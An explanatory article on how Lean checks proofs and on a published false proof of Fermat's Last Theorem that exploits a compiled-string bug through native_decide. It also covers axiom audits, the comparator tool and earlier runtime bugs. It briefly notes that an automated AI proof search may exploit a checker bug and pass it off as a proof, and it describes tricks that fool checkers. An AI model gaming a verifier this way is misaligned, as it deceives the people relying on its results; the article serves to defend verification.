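# The Trail of Bits false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and trust in the Lean proof assistant

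## How Lean checks a proof and what the user has to trust

On 9 September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of code that the proof assistant Lean had marked as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The code contains no argument about this equation. It exploits a bug in how Lean computes with text strings, and the core of Lean that checks proofs was not at fault.

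A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, and it has since become more popular than older proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that people review. In 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich set up a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, to develop the program. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, part of the appeal is that no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so mathematicians rely on authors and journals they already know. A proof that Lean has checked should be usable whoever wrote it, including an AI system, though how far that holds depends on what the check involves.

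### From source text to proof term

Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an expression of type "integer". Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking a type. The following theorem adapts an example from *Tactics*, a chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with words in place of the original letters:

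```
theorem weather (rain wind : Prop) (hr : rain) (hw : wind) :
    rain ∧ wind ∧ rain := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  apply And.intro
  exact hw
  exact hr
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces the propositions `rain` and `wind`, and assumes a proof of each, called `hr` and `hw`. The second line gives the statement to prove, in which ∧ means "and". The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that build a proof. Lean starts with the whole statement as its only goal. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B together make a proof of A ∧ B, so it leaves two smaller goals, `rain` and `wind ∧ rain`. `exact hr` proves `rain` with the assumed proof. The second `apply And.intro` splits `wind ∧ rain` into `wind` and `rain`, and the last two lines prove them.

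Before anything checks this proof, Lean has to translate it. It parses the text into a syntax tree, expands any shorthand, and then elaborates the result, which means turning what the user wrote into a much simpler core language with all the implicit details filled in. Running the tactics is part of elaboration. Here it produces a single expression, the proof term:

```
fun rain wind hr hw => ⟨hr, hw, hr⟩
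```

This term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns the three required proofs in order. It contains no record of the five tactics, and a two-tactic script produces exactly the same term.

Once the term is complete, the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs, computes the term's type from the inside out. Since `hw` proves `wind` and `hr` proves `rain`, the inner pair proves `wind ∧ rain`, and putting `hr` in front gives a proof of `rain ∧ wind ∧ rain`. The kernel compares that type with the statement of the theorem and accepts the term because they match. If a buggy tactic had produced `⟨hr, hr, hr⟩` instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because the second `hr` proves `rain` where the statement requires a proof of `wind`.

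Users don't need to trust tactics, because the kernel checks the terms that tactics produce. A tactic can be thousands of lines long, call outside programs or contain mistakes, and the worst outcome should be a term that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, calls this design by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. It lets a user ignore bugs in the search for a proof and rely on a small program that checks the result.

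Lean's kernel leaves out a good deal, but it is less simple than the word "small" suggests. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, it does not analyse whether recursive functions terminate, because elaboration has already rewritten them using primitive operations that are guaranteed to terminate. But it still has to handle user-defined data types and decide when two expressions are equal by definition, and it has built-in shortcuts for arithmetic on natural numbers and for strings. The developers wrote it in C++, and a mistake in any of that code could in principle let a false proof through. Other people have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, partly so that they can be checked against each other.

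The elaborator also matters more than the de Bruijn criterion implies. It translates the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel checks only the translation. If notation in the file makes a statement elaborate to something other than what it appears to say, the kernel will correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

### Axioms, `sorry` and proofs of False

A proof term can appeal to axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones for ordinary mathematics:

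- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, one can pick an element from it.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group objects together under some relation, related objects become equal in the resulting collection.

Almost nobody worries about these axioms, which together give Lean the classical reasoning most mathematicians use, including the law that every proposition is either true or false.

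Users can add their own axioms. Lean's *Axioms* explains that Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is true, or even whether it is consistent with the others. Lean does keep track of which axioms each proof depends on.

Lean users write `sorry` as a placeholder where a proof is missing. This lets a team on a long project state lemmas without proving them and check that the main theorem would follow. Lean fills each gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement, so a finished proof should not depend on it.

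Soundness is the property that a checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Failures of soundness spread in a way that ordinary software bugs do not, and a short derivation shows how. Suppose someone has a proof of a statement A and also a proof of not-A. In Lean, not-A is by definition the implication "A implies False", where False is a proposition with no valid proofs. Applying that implication to the proof of A gives a proof of False. And from a proof of False, the logic permits any conclusion: to prove a statement from False one must deal with every way in which False could have come about, and there are none, so the work is already done. Lean's own documentation demonstrates this last step by adding False as an axiom on purpose and deriving a wrong equation from it. The same trick works for any bad sum:

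```
axiom contradiction_found : False
theorem bad_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := contradiction_found.elim
```

The second line works equally well with Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation, in place of `2 + 2 = 5`. This is why people who look for bugs in proof checkers usually aim for a proof of False rather than a proof of a particular theorem. Such a bug doesn't affect proofs that don't use the faulty rule, but a reader who knows only that the checker accepted a proof can't tell whether it uses that rule.

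### Two ways to compute a value

Many proofs contain calculations. Lean's documentation gives the simple example that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean can check such a calculation in two quite different ways.

The first is reduction, in which Lean replaces each function with its definition in Lean's logic and simplifies step by step until the two sides of the equation are identical. The kernel can carry out or repeat every step itself, so the user doesn't have to trust anything new. But reduction can be slow, and it gets stuck on some definitions before reaching an answer.

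The second way is native evaluation. Lean compiles the function to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without checking it. This can be much faster for a big calculation. But the compiled code and the logical definition are different objects, even when both come from the same source text. Elaboration sends the compiler a recursive function with its recursion intact, and sends the kernel a version rewritten in terms of primitive operations. The compiler then removes types and proofs, which Lean's tutorial explains are not needed in compiled programs, and translates the rest into C. A C compiler turns that into machine code.

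Library authors can widen the gap. The `implemented_by` annotation makes the compiler use a different Lean function in place of the one in the logic, and `extern` substitutes a function from outside Lean, typically one written in C. These replacements can make programs more efficient. For example, the number 1,000 in the logic is zero with "plus one" applied a thousand times, which would be a very inefficient way for a program to store it. But Lean does not require a proof that the replacement agrees with the original, so the person who wrote the annotation is responsible for making sure it does on every possible input.

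The tactic `native_decide` uses native evaluation to prove statements for which Lean has a decision procedure. Such a procedure is a function that returns true or false, together with a proof inside the logic that the statement holds if the function returns true. According to Lean's developer documentation, `native_decide` compiles the procedure for the statement at hand and runs it. If the result is false, the tactic fails. If the result is true, the tactic adds a new axiom stating that the procedure returns true, and derives the theorem from that axiom. The kernel checks the derivation but accepts the axiom without proof.

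A correct kernel can therefore accept a false theorem through native evaluation. Suppose the logical definition of a function f gives the value a for an input x, but the compiled code returns a different value, b. Reduction proves f(x) = a, and native evaluation adds the axiom f(x) = b, so a = b. Lean can also prove a ≠ b because the values are different. This contradiction proves False, from which any statement follows. Trail of Bits used this pattern with a string function.

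The trusted code base of a proof is all the software that must be correct for the proof to be reliable. For an ordinary proof, this is roughly the kernel, plus the operating system and hardware it runs on. A proof that uses `native_decide` adds the Lean compiler, the C compiler, the runtime (the support code, largely C and C++, that compiled Lean programs call) and every hand-written replacement the calculation uses. Lean users disagree about how much to trust this larger code base.

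Lean 4.29, released on 27 March 2026, changed how this trust shows up in a proof. In earlier versions, `native_decide` left a special expression in the proof term, which the kernel evaluated by calling compiled code. All such proofs depended on the same general-purpose axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Formally, `Lean.trustCompiler` states only that True is true. It served to flag that the proof relied on the compiler somewhere, but it didn't show what the compiler had computed or how many times.

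Under the new scheme, the tactic runs the calculation itself, before the kernel gets involved, and records the result as a separate named axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) lists the change as one axiom per native computation. Joachim Breitner announced it to Lean users in February in *Heads up* (2026). In his example, an entry named `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` replaced the two old axioms in a theorem's list of dependencies. The name identifies the theorem (`bv_axiomCheck`) and the tactic (`bv_decide`, which handles statements about fixed-width machine numbers). In an editor, the user can click on the name to jump to the place in the proof where the calculation happened.

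Users still have to trust about as much as before, because the compiler can still be wrong, and an axiom that records a wrong answer is still false. But a sceptical reader can now see every equation that depends on compiled code and could try to confirm each one by other means. The kernel also no longer has to call compiled code during a check. The developers removed the old mechanism completely in version 4.35.

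### Honest proofs, malicious proofs and four levels of checking

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts from malicious code in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which as of early December 2026 describes four checks of increasing strength. They call an attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may be full of mistakes, and so may the tactics it uses, but it contains nothing whose only purpose is to get around the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine.

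The developers put AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is defensible even if the AI system has no bad intent. An honest author stops after finding a proof, but an automated search that stops when the checker accepts its output may have found a bug in the checker instead, and the two results look alike from the outside.

The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem when Lean has elaborated its statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. The developers consider this enough for everyday work. It catches unfinished proofs, an explicit `sorry` in the theorem itself and unintentional bugs in tactics. But the check marks still appear if the theorem relies on a lemma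 that someone left unproved with `sorry`, or if the proof depends on a false axiom, as the Fermat "proof" did.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Normally the list contains at most `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If it includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means that the proof uses native evaluation, and any other name is an axiom that somebody added by hand. For the code that Trail of Bits published, the command lists the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, so this one command is enough to reveal the use of native evaluation. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce a proof, includes a clean list among its conditions.

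This check is probably the most useful of the four for the effort involved, since it takes seconds and catches most accidental errors. Its weakness is that it relies on the honesty of whoever wrote the imported libraries. The list comes from the same running copy of Lean that processed the proof, and Lean is unusually open in that its tactics are programs and can do anything a program can. For example, a tactic can use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

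When Lean finishes with a file, it saves the resulting definitions and proofs in a compiled .olean file. A separate tool, lean4checker, reads these saved files and sends everything in them through the kernel again. A theorem that was recorded without passing the kernel now has to pass it. The replay also guards against accidental faults in how Lean tracks what the kernel has approved, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel. The developers recommend running lean4checker routinely as part of a project's automated tests.

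A determined attacker can still get past the replay. lean4checker assumes that the saved files are well formed, and an attacker could exploit this with a corrupt file. A more basic problem is that the user has to build the project to produce the saved files, and building it runs its tactics. Hostile tactics can tamper with the user's computer before lean4checker starts, and after that no result from that computer can be trusted much. The replay also doesn't help if the proof has used Lean's flexible notation to change what the theorem's statement means.

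**Comparator and external checkers.** The developers reserve what they call the gold standard of proof checking for high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI. The main tool for this standard is comparator. The Lean Focused Research Organization first built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where contestants' programs submit proofs that nobody has time to read.

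Comparator separates the question from the answer. The person who wants a proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should go. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. Comparator then works through several steps, which Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's own documentation, sets out:

1. It builds both files inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what hostile code can do to the rest of the computer.
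2. It exports the results to a plain data format and from then on works only with the exported data, out of reach of the code that ran during the build.
3. It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the theorem in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses, however deeply buried.
4. It confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, normally the three standard ones.
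5. It sends the proof through the kernel once more.

The comparison of statements catches an author who quietly redefines a symbol to make a hard theorem easy, a trick that can pass all three weaker checks. The axiom list turns a warning that a reader might overlook into a rejection. With the standard settings, comparator rejects any proof that relies on native evaluation, including the Fermat "proof".

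Exporting the proof also lets the user recheck it with an external checker, a program run separately from Lean. A prominent example is nanoda, which was written in Rust, independently of Lean's C++ kernel. *nanoda lib* describes it as reading files that Lean's export tool produces. A coding error in the official kernel is unlikely to recur in nanoda in the same form, so nanoda should reject a false proof that exploits the error.

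In mid-2026, a user who wanted a second kernel to check a proof had to install nanoda separately and switch it on. Lean now includes comparator as the command `lake comparator`, along with several kernels: the official one, nanoda, a partly verified checker called lean4lean, and two verified checkers, which have been formally proved to accept no false statement. The option `--paranoid` checks a proof with several independently written kernels, and the developers advise always using it when a proof might be malicious.

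Even then, the user still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox works, comparator's own code is correct, and no single bug affects all the checkers. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares several checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, where the user trusts only that the area shared by all the circles contains no error. Each extra checker can shrink that area, though probably by less than if the checkers' errors were independent, since people who implement the same logic tend to find the same parts difficult.

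The last assumption, which no checker can remove, is that the challenge file states the right problem. Someone has to make sure of this, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement the reader had in mind. Comparator's documentation gives an example. Suppose a challenge is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true or false. The challenge leaves a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if the answer does. A solver can fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if it holds, which takes one line, and every kernel will accept the proof. For challenges of this type, the documentation calls for an additional verifier, possibly a human, to look at what the solver put in the blank.

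## The Trail of Bits bug: a string function and a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Marc Ilunga wrote the 9 September post for Trail of Bits, a software auditing firm. Its staff came across the bug while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review skill, a set of instructions that a model can load for one kind of task. Ilunga doesn't say how much of the work the model did, or who thought of turning the bug into a proof.

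The post opens with a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside Fermat's Last Theorem, because the kernel had accepted a proof of it. Every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1 had the bug.

Trail of Bits chose the theorem as a joke about the length of proofs. In the 17th century, Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a marvellous proof that was too long to fit in the margin of his page, and Anthropic had recently announced a genuine Lean proof of 13 million lines. The Trail of Bits proof is short enough to fit in a margin. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the theorem is true even though the proof in the screenshot is wrong.

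### Cutting a string at a byte position

The bug is in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that takes a string and two positions and returns a copy of the text between them.

The positions count bytes, not characters. Lean stores text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each plain English letter and two to four bytes for every other character. Lean's documentation often uses the example "L∃∀N", in which ∃ and ∀ take three bytes each, so the string has four characters but eight bytes. Its characters start at positions 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the string ends at position 8. A slice from 1 to 4 is "∃".

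A slice from 1 to 3 makes no sense, because position 3 is in the middle of ∃, and neither does a slice that starts at position 50. But a program can pass either one to the function, because a raw position in Lean is only a wrapped natural number that isn't tied to any particular string. The Lean Language Reference's *Strings* recommends a newer type, `String.Pos`, which combines the number with a proof that it is a valid position in a specific string. A program can't use this type for position 50 of "L∃∀N", because nobody can prove that the position is valid.

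The developers now label the raw function legacy, but people still use it because it is convenient. In January, Wieser (2026) asked in *Basic string slicing* how to slice "hello world" now that Lean no longer accepted the old notation. The only replacement he had found was "very verbose". Another user, Robin Arnez, suggested `String.Pos.Raw.extract` for text that contains only one-byte characters.

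Like many basic functions in Lean, this one has a logical definition and a separate runtime implementation. In the logic, a string is an array of bytes with a proof that the bytes are valid UTF-8, and the definition works on that array. When a program runs, a string is a block of memory that holds a header, the number of bytes in use, the space available, the number of characters and then the text. The runtime implementation extracts part of the string from that block.

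According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers chose a logical model close to the runtime's representation so that the two would fit together well, and they mostly do. But natural numbers in the logic have no upper limit, while the byte count in the memory block must fit in a fixed-size field. Very large positions are a likely place for the two versions to disagree, although Trail of Bits does not explain exactly what went wrong inside the runtime.

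The firm reports that it asked for a one-byte slice of a string at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives the empty string, which is reasonable because the original string has no text there. But the compiled code returned the entire original string.

### From an empty slice to Fermat's Last Theorem

For the original string, Trail of Bits used Fermat's phrase "a truly marvelous proof". Call this string s, and call the one-byte slice t.

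The first half of the trick uses reduction. Lean replaces the slicing function with its definition and simplifies until it gets t = "", where "" is the empty string. This equation is true, and the kernel can check it in the ordinary way.

The second half uses native evaluation. Lean's library has a function that decides whether two strings are equal, so `native_decide` can compile and run the comparison for t = s. The compiled slicing function returns the whole of s, so the program compares s with itself and returns true. The tactic records that result as an axiom and derives t = s. This equation is false, but the kernel accepts it because it doesn't repeat the calculation.

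Since the slice t equals both "" and s, the empty string equals s. But Lean can also prove that they differ, because the empty string has length 0, s is longer, and equal strings have equal lengths. Together, the two results give a proof of False, from which Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem.

The only wrong statement in this chain is the axiom behind t = s. The kernel checked the other steps correctly, including the last one, and established that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that axiom. This is why Trail of Bits says it did not find a kernel soundness bug. Its post links to a real one, #14806, which the developers fixed in the same release.

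### Garbage in, garbage out

Lean users had discussed the odd behaviour of this function two years earlier, in June 2024, when it was still named `String.extract`. In *the way String.extract handles invalid byte positions*, Cha (2024) posted slices of "ㄱㄴㄷ", a string of three Korean letters that take three bytes each. The slice from 0 to 3 was the first letter, as expected. The slices from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, which end partway through the first letter, returned the whole string. Cha thought it would be better to return only the first letter. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's lead developers, replied that without some further reason to change it, "the rule is garbage in, garbage out".

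Mario Carneiro then explained that the function treated any invalid position as the end of the string. Position 1 is invalid in "ㄱㄴㄷ", so the slice from 0 to 1 became the slice from 0 to the end.

This rule breaks some useful laws. For example, Cha wanted to prove that the slice from i to k is the slice from i to j followed by the slice from j to k. This fails when i = 3, j = 4 and k = 6. The slice from 3 to 6 is "ㄴ", but the slice from 3 to 4 is "ㄴㄷ", because 4 is invalid and counts as the end. The slice from 4 to 6 is empty, so joining the two pieces gives "ㄴㄷ", one letter too many. The law holds if all three positions are valid, and Carneiro advised Cha to add that condition.

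When Cha asked why the function accepted invalid positions, Carneiro answered that it was easier in practice not to demand extra proofs from the caller. He added that people should not expect a useful value for such positions.

Under Carneiro's rule, the slice in the Fermat proof should be empty, because both of its positions lie far beyond the end of the string and therefore count as the end. The logical definition also gives an empty slice. In 2024, nobody in Cha's discussion mentioned a case where the compiled code broke the rule.

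Someone who asks for byte 50 of an eight-byte string has made a mistake, and in a programming language it hardly matters which string comes back. But in a system that also accepts the results of compiled code as axioms, the compiled code has to return the same result as the logical definition for every input. This includes inputs that no sensible program would use, because someone who wants a proof of False can pick the input.

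The function's current documentation says that the result is "unspecified" for invalid positions. That is useful advice for programmers, but it isn't true in Lean's logic, where the definition gives a result for every pair of positions and the kernel can compute it.

Lean also lets programmers leave a value unspecified in the logic, by declaring a function opaque so that the kernel can't use its definition. The library does this for the function that computes a string's hash, a number that programs use to look the string up quickly. Since the logic doesn't determine which number is the hash of "abc", compiled code can return any number without causing a contradiction, provided it always returns the same one. But nobody can prove much about an opaque function, which would be a serious drawback for string slicing, since people like Cha want to prove theorems about it.

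### Two faults and two fixes

Trail of Bits reported the problem as issue #14684, and it turned out to contain two separate faults.

One was a use-after-free, a memory-safety fault in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and releases the object's memory when none remain. That memory may then be filled with something else, so a program that still uses it may crash or return nonsense. If an attacker controls what the memory contains, the consequences can be much worse. The fault could affect any compiled Lean program that passed gigantic positions to the function, whether or not the program had anything to do with proofs.

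The other fault was the difference in meaning. The program returns a valid string, but not the one that the logical definition gives, and it needn't crash or show any other sign of error. The false proof relies on this difference.

About 90 minutes after the report, the contributor hargoniX opened #14687 to fix the memory fault, and the Lean team merged it roughly three hours after the report. The difference in meaning remained until another contributor, Rob23oba, fixed it with #14717 five days after the report. That change also adds a faster routine for the newer `String.extract`, which can skip the checks because its callers have already proved that their positions are valid.

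The quick response to the memory fault is understandable because a use-after-free can be a security hole in ordinary software, and fixing it may only require stopping the function from accessing the wrong memory. Removing the difference in meaning between the compiled code and the definition requires making the code match the definition on all inputs.

Both fixes appear in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1 (2026-08-10)* (2026), the notes for a release candidate (a trial version that comes before the stable one). Trail of Bits must have reported the bug by about 5 August, since the second fix came five days after the report. The post followed on 9 September, and the stable version, 4.34.0, came out on 14 September.

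No stable release contained the fixes until five days after the post, so until then anyone with the newest stable version could reproduce the false proof. Security firms often wait to publish until most users can install a repaired version. Publishing early probably did little harm here, because the fixes had been public for a month and anyone who checks the list of axioms behind a false proof of this kind can see a reason to distrust it.

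The release notes also indicate how the developers classified the two faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) has a prominent section on kernel soundness, which describes three ways to prove False that the release closes. The notes list the string fixes separately, further down under "Performance and Robustness", next to a fix for files that Lean cut short when the disk was full.

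This classification seems right for the difference in meaning, since the kernel never relied on the compiled slicing function to check a proof. The memory fault is less clear, because a fault in the runtime can affect soundness even if it lies outside the kernel's own code. The official kernel runs on the same runtime as other Lean code, and one of the three soundness fixes in 4.34.0 concerns a different memory fault in that runtime, which could be used to cause a use-after-free in the kernel and then to prove False. Neither Trail of Bits nor the Lean developers report that anyone did this with the slicing function.

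### What the four levels of checking show

The Fermat proof rested on a false axiom that `native_decide` had declared. The blue check marks appeared beside the theorem, as the documentation suggests they would in such a case.

A reader could easily miss this. The tactic adds the axiom while it runs, so someone who searches the source text for declared axioms may find none. The tactic's name is easy to spot in a file of a few lines, but in a large project those lines could be several imports away from the theorem that depends on them.

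The command `#print axioms` finds the axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, wherever it is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its long proof relies only on the three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`, so the same command can distinguish the real proof from the fake.

Because of the change Breitner announced in February, a reader can also use the axiom's name to find the calculation behind it. Here the calculation compares two strings of text, which has no obvious relevance to a proof about powers of whole numbers. A false result about strings would be harder to spot in a proof that legitimately involved strings.

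Rechecking the saved proof with lean4checker would probably add nothing, because the kernel already accepted it. Up to version 4.28, the documentation warned that external checkers could not check proofs that used native evaluation, because they lacked access to the Lean compiler. Now the file records the result as an axiom, and a checker that accepts the axiom should accept everything that follows from it.

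Trail of Bits does not report running comparator on the proof, but comparator's rules would reject it based on the list of permitted axioms alone. Comparator's other main protections would not have helped, because the theorem could match the challenge exactly, the build could leave the sandbox untouched, and several independent kernels could verify that the theorem follows from the axioms in the file.

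Rebuilding the proof from source with Lean 4.34.0 should also expose it. In that version the compiled function agrees with its definition, so the comparison of t with s should return false and `native_decide` should fail. Updating Lean without rebuilding the proof doesn't help, because a file compiled by an older version still contains the old axiom.

### How much the bug matters

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) describes two extreme reactions to a mathematical paper that comes with Lean code. Some people might say the paper must be correct because that is how Lean works, while others might say that Lean has had a soundness bug and could have more, so a check in Lean doesn't tell us much. Other events prompted the post, but the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem invites a similar pair of reactions, either that Lean is broken or that nothing important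 happened.

The case that Lean is broken starts with the screenshot. Lean is supposed to reject bad proofs, but it displayed its usual sign of success beside an argument that has nothing to do with the theorem. The trick worked in every stable version, without modifying Lean or corrupting a file, and used a tactic and a string function that come with Lean.

A Xena post gives a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. The post explains that Lean will accept this as a statement but that no proof of it will compile. Mathematicians rely on this all the time, because a failed proof is often the first sign of a mistake in the statement. In Lean 4.33.1, a proof of the careless version could have compiled in the same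 way as the Trail of Bits proof.

The bug gives little reason to doubt other theorems that Lean has checked, although "Lean is broken" suggests otherwise. It can affect a proof only through native evaluation, which leaves a visible axiom. If a theorem's honestly produced list of axioms contains only the three standard ones, the bug can't have helped to prove it. Mathlib, which most formal mathematics in Lean builds on, does not allow `native_decide`.

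Even among proofs that use native evaluation, few would be at risk. The calculation would have to cut a string at an extremely large position, and it's hard to see why an honest proof would do that. The tactic `bv_decide` also relies on compiled code, but it works with fixed-width machine numbers. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation inside honest tactics like this one as generally trustworthy, on the grounds that the extra code a user has to trust is fixed and vetted. The string bug weakens that argument a little, because the faulty function was part of that code, but it doesn't show that any particular `bv_decide` proof is wrong.

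The case for "nothing happened" is that everyone had been warned. The documentation says that native evaluation can lead to invalid proofs whenever its result differs from the kernel's, which is what Trail of Bits demonstrated. This was also not the first false proof by that route. In December 2025, *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) already said that the tactic had "known exploits that prove false". On this view, a proof that depends on `native_decide` was never fully checked, and Trail of Bits merely supplied an entertaining example.

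This is closer to the truth, but it overlooks, among other things, that people and AI systems do use `native_decide`. GasStationManager named Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 as AI systems known to produce proofs that contain it, and considered most of these uses harmless. Rejecting all such proofs would mean discarding many correct results. Readers therefore need some idea of how reliable the compiled code is, and a bug in a basic string function is evidence about that.

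The error also matters because it was in code that the Lean developers ship to everyone. Lean lets users attach their own replacement code to a function, so a dishonest author can write a replacement that returns wrong answers and then use native evaluation to prove False. That shows only that users shouldn't trust code from a dishonest author. In the Fermat proof, a reviewer who carefully read the submitted file and found no suspicious replacements would still have had no reason to expect the runtime's own slicing function to be wrong.

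The most important omission concerns software verification. Lean is also a programming language, and people use it to write programs and prove that they behave correctly. Such a proof is about the logical definitions of the program's functions, but the computer runs the compiled code. For example, someone could prove that a program always gets an empty string when it reads past the end of a document. The theorem would be true and its proof could be flawless, but with the faulty function, the running program could return the whole document if the position were large enough.

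No level of proof checking would catch this. The proof doesn't use native evaluation, so it contains no false axiom. `#print axioms` would list nothing unusual, and comparator would rightly accept the proof. The error is in assuming that the compiled program behaves as defined. No one has reported that the string bug affected a real verified program, and the enormous position makes an accident unlikely. But avoiding `native_decide` doesn't help here, because the programmer never used it.

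For proofs that do contain `native_decide`, GasStationManager proposed a way to sort the harmless ones from the rest. A use of the tactic counts as verified once a person or an AI system finds another Lean proof of the same goal that doesn't use it. This would work well on the Fermat proof if the search targeted the goal that `native_decide` settled, which was the false equation between a slice and a whole string. If Lean's logic is consistent, that equation can't be proved without a false axiom. A search for another proof of Fermat's Last Theorem itself could succeed, because one exists, and that would make the trick look harmless.

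However, a failed search doesn't show that anything is wrong. People often use native evaluation because the calculation is too long for reduction, and in those cases a replacement may be hard to find even when the result is correct.

Trail of Bits took a middle position. Ilunga advises readers to follow Lean's guidance on handling proofs from outside sources, and to use `native_decide` with care because it requires them to trust the compiler as well. He expects machine-checked proofs to bring an unprecedented level of trust to mathematics and critical software. He also thinks more work is needed to stop people from exploiting bugs in proof assistants to pass off bad proofs, and cites lean4lean and other alternative kernels as examples of such work.

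The advice about `native_decide` applies to this bug, but the examples are less relevant. Alternative kernels defend well against errors in the official kernel, but the official kernel made no error in the Fermat proof, and another kernel would never run the compiled string function. To catch this kind of bug before someone exploits it, people have to compare the runtime's functions with their logical definitions, including on inputs that seem not worth testing.

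## Two earlier bugs in Lean's compiled code

The string bug that Trail of Bits used had precedents. In December 2025, a Lean user found that a basic array function could give two different answers, which was enough to prove False. In April 2026, an experiment on a compression program with a machine-checked proof of correctness exposed a serious memory bug in Lean's runtime. Neither bug was in Lean's kernel. Both are relevant to whether a proof should ever rely on the results of compiled code, which Lean users have debated since at least early 2025.

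### An array function with two answers

`Array.foldl` goes through an array (a numbered list of values) from left to right and combines the values one by one. With addition and an initial value of 0, it computes their sum. The caller can also choose the start and stop positions.

In *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, dated 22 December, cmlsharp (2025) summed an array containing 1, 2 and 3 up to position 5, which is past the end. The logical definition replaces an out-of-range stop position with the array's length, so it adds all three numbers and gets 6. The faster function that the compiler substitutes skipped the addition and returned the initial value, 0. Reduction therefore proves that the sum is 6, while `native_decide` proves that it is 0, which is a contradiction.

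The string bug required an enormous position, but a stop position too large by one could trigger this one, and a programmer could easily make that mistake. Few proofs written in good faith were likely to trigger it, though, because most callers omit the stop position, and Lean then uses the array's length.

Others in the discussion took the news calmly. Eric Wieser renamed the thread to avoid attracting unnecessary attention. He wrote that `native_decide` was "well-known to have soundness bugs" but that reporting each one was still very valuable. cmlsharp filed the bug as issue #11773, and Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, posted a fix (#11774) 57 minutes after the first message.

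Either answer would have removed the contradiction. cmlsharp thought the fix used the initial value, but would have preferred the other answer. cmlsharp quickly surveyed other programming languages and found that most either report an error when the stop position is too large or lower it to the array's length. Böving suggested writing up a proposal.

The next morning GasStationManager reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found a fault in the repaired version. If the start position was also past the end, the program could crash by trying to read memory that didn't belong to it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0 (2026-02-17)* (2026) lists three related fixes, one of which corrects an "oversight" in another. According to the notes, the original mismatch affected three array types and was exploitable only through `native_decide`.

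cmlsharp also suggested a more lasting remedy, which was to prove in Lean that the fast array functions give the same results as their definitions. One obstacle is that the fast functions store positions in fixed-size machine integers, while an array in Lean's logic can have any length. Lean's documentation promises that a real array always fits, but nobody can prove this inside the logic. The theorem would therefore have to say that the two versions agree if the array is short enough. Anyone who tried to prove this for `Array.foldl` would have got stuck on the faulty case. It would be harder to do the same for the string function, because its compiled version belongs to the runtime and a Lean theorem can't refer to it directly.

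Seven weeks before the array bug, Irving (2025) posted a proof of False that used 64-bit integers, in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*. These integers run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again at 0, so converting 2⁶⁴ to this type gives 0, and subtracting 1 then gives the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The kernel computed this value, but the compiled code returned 1. Böving fixed the bug in under five hours.

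### A verified program on an unverified runtime

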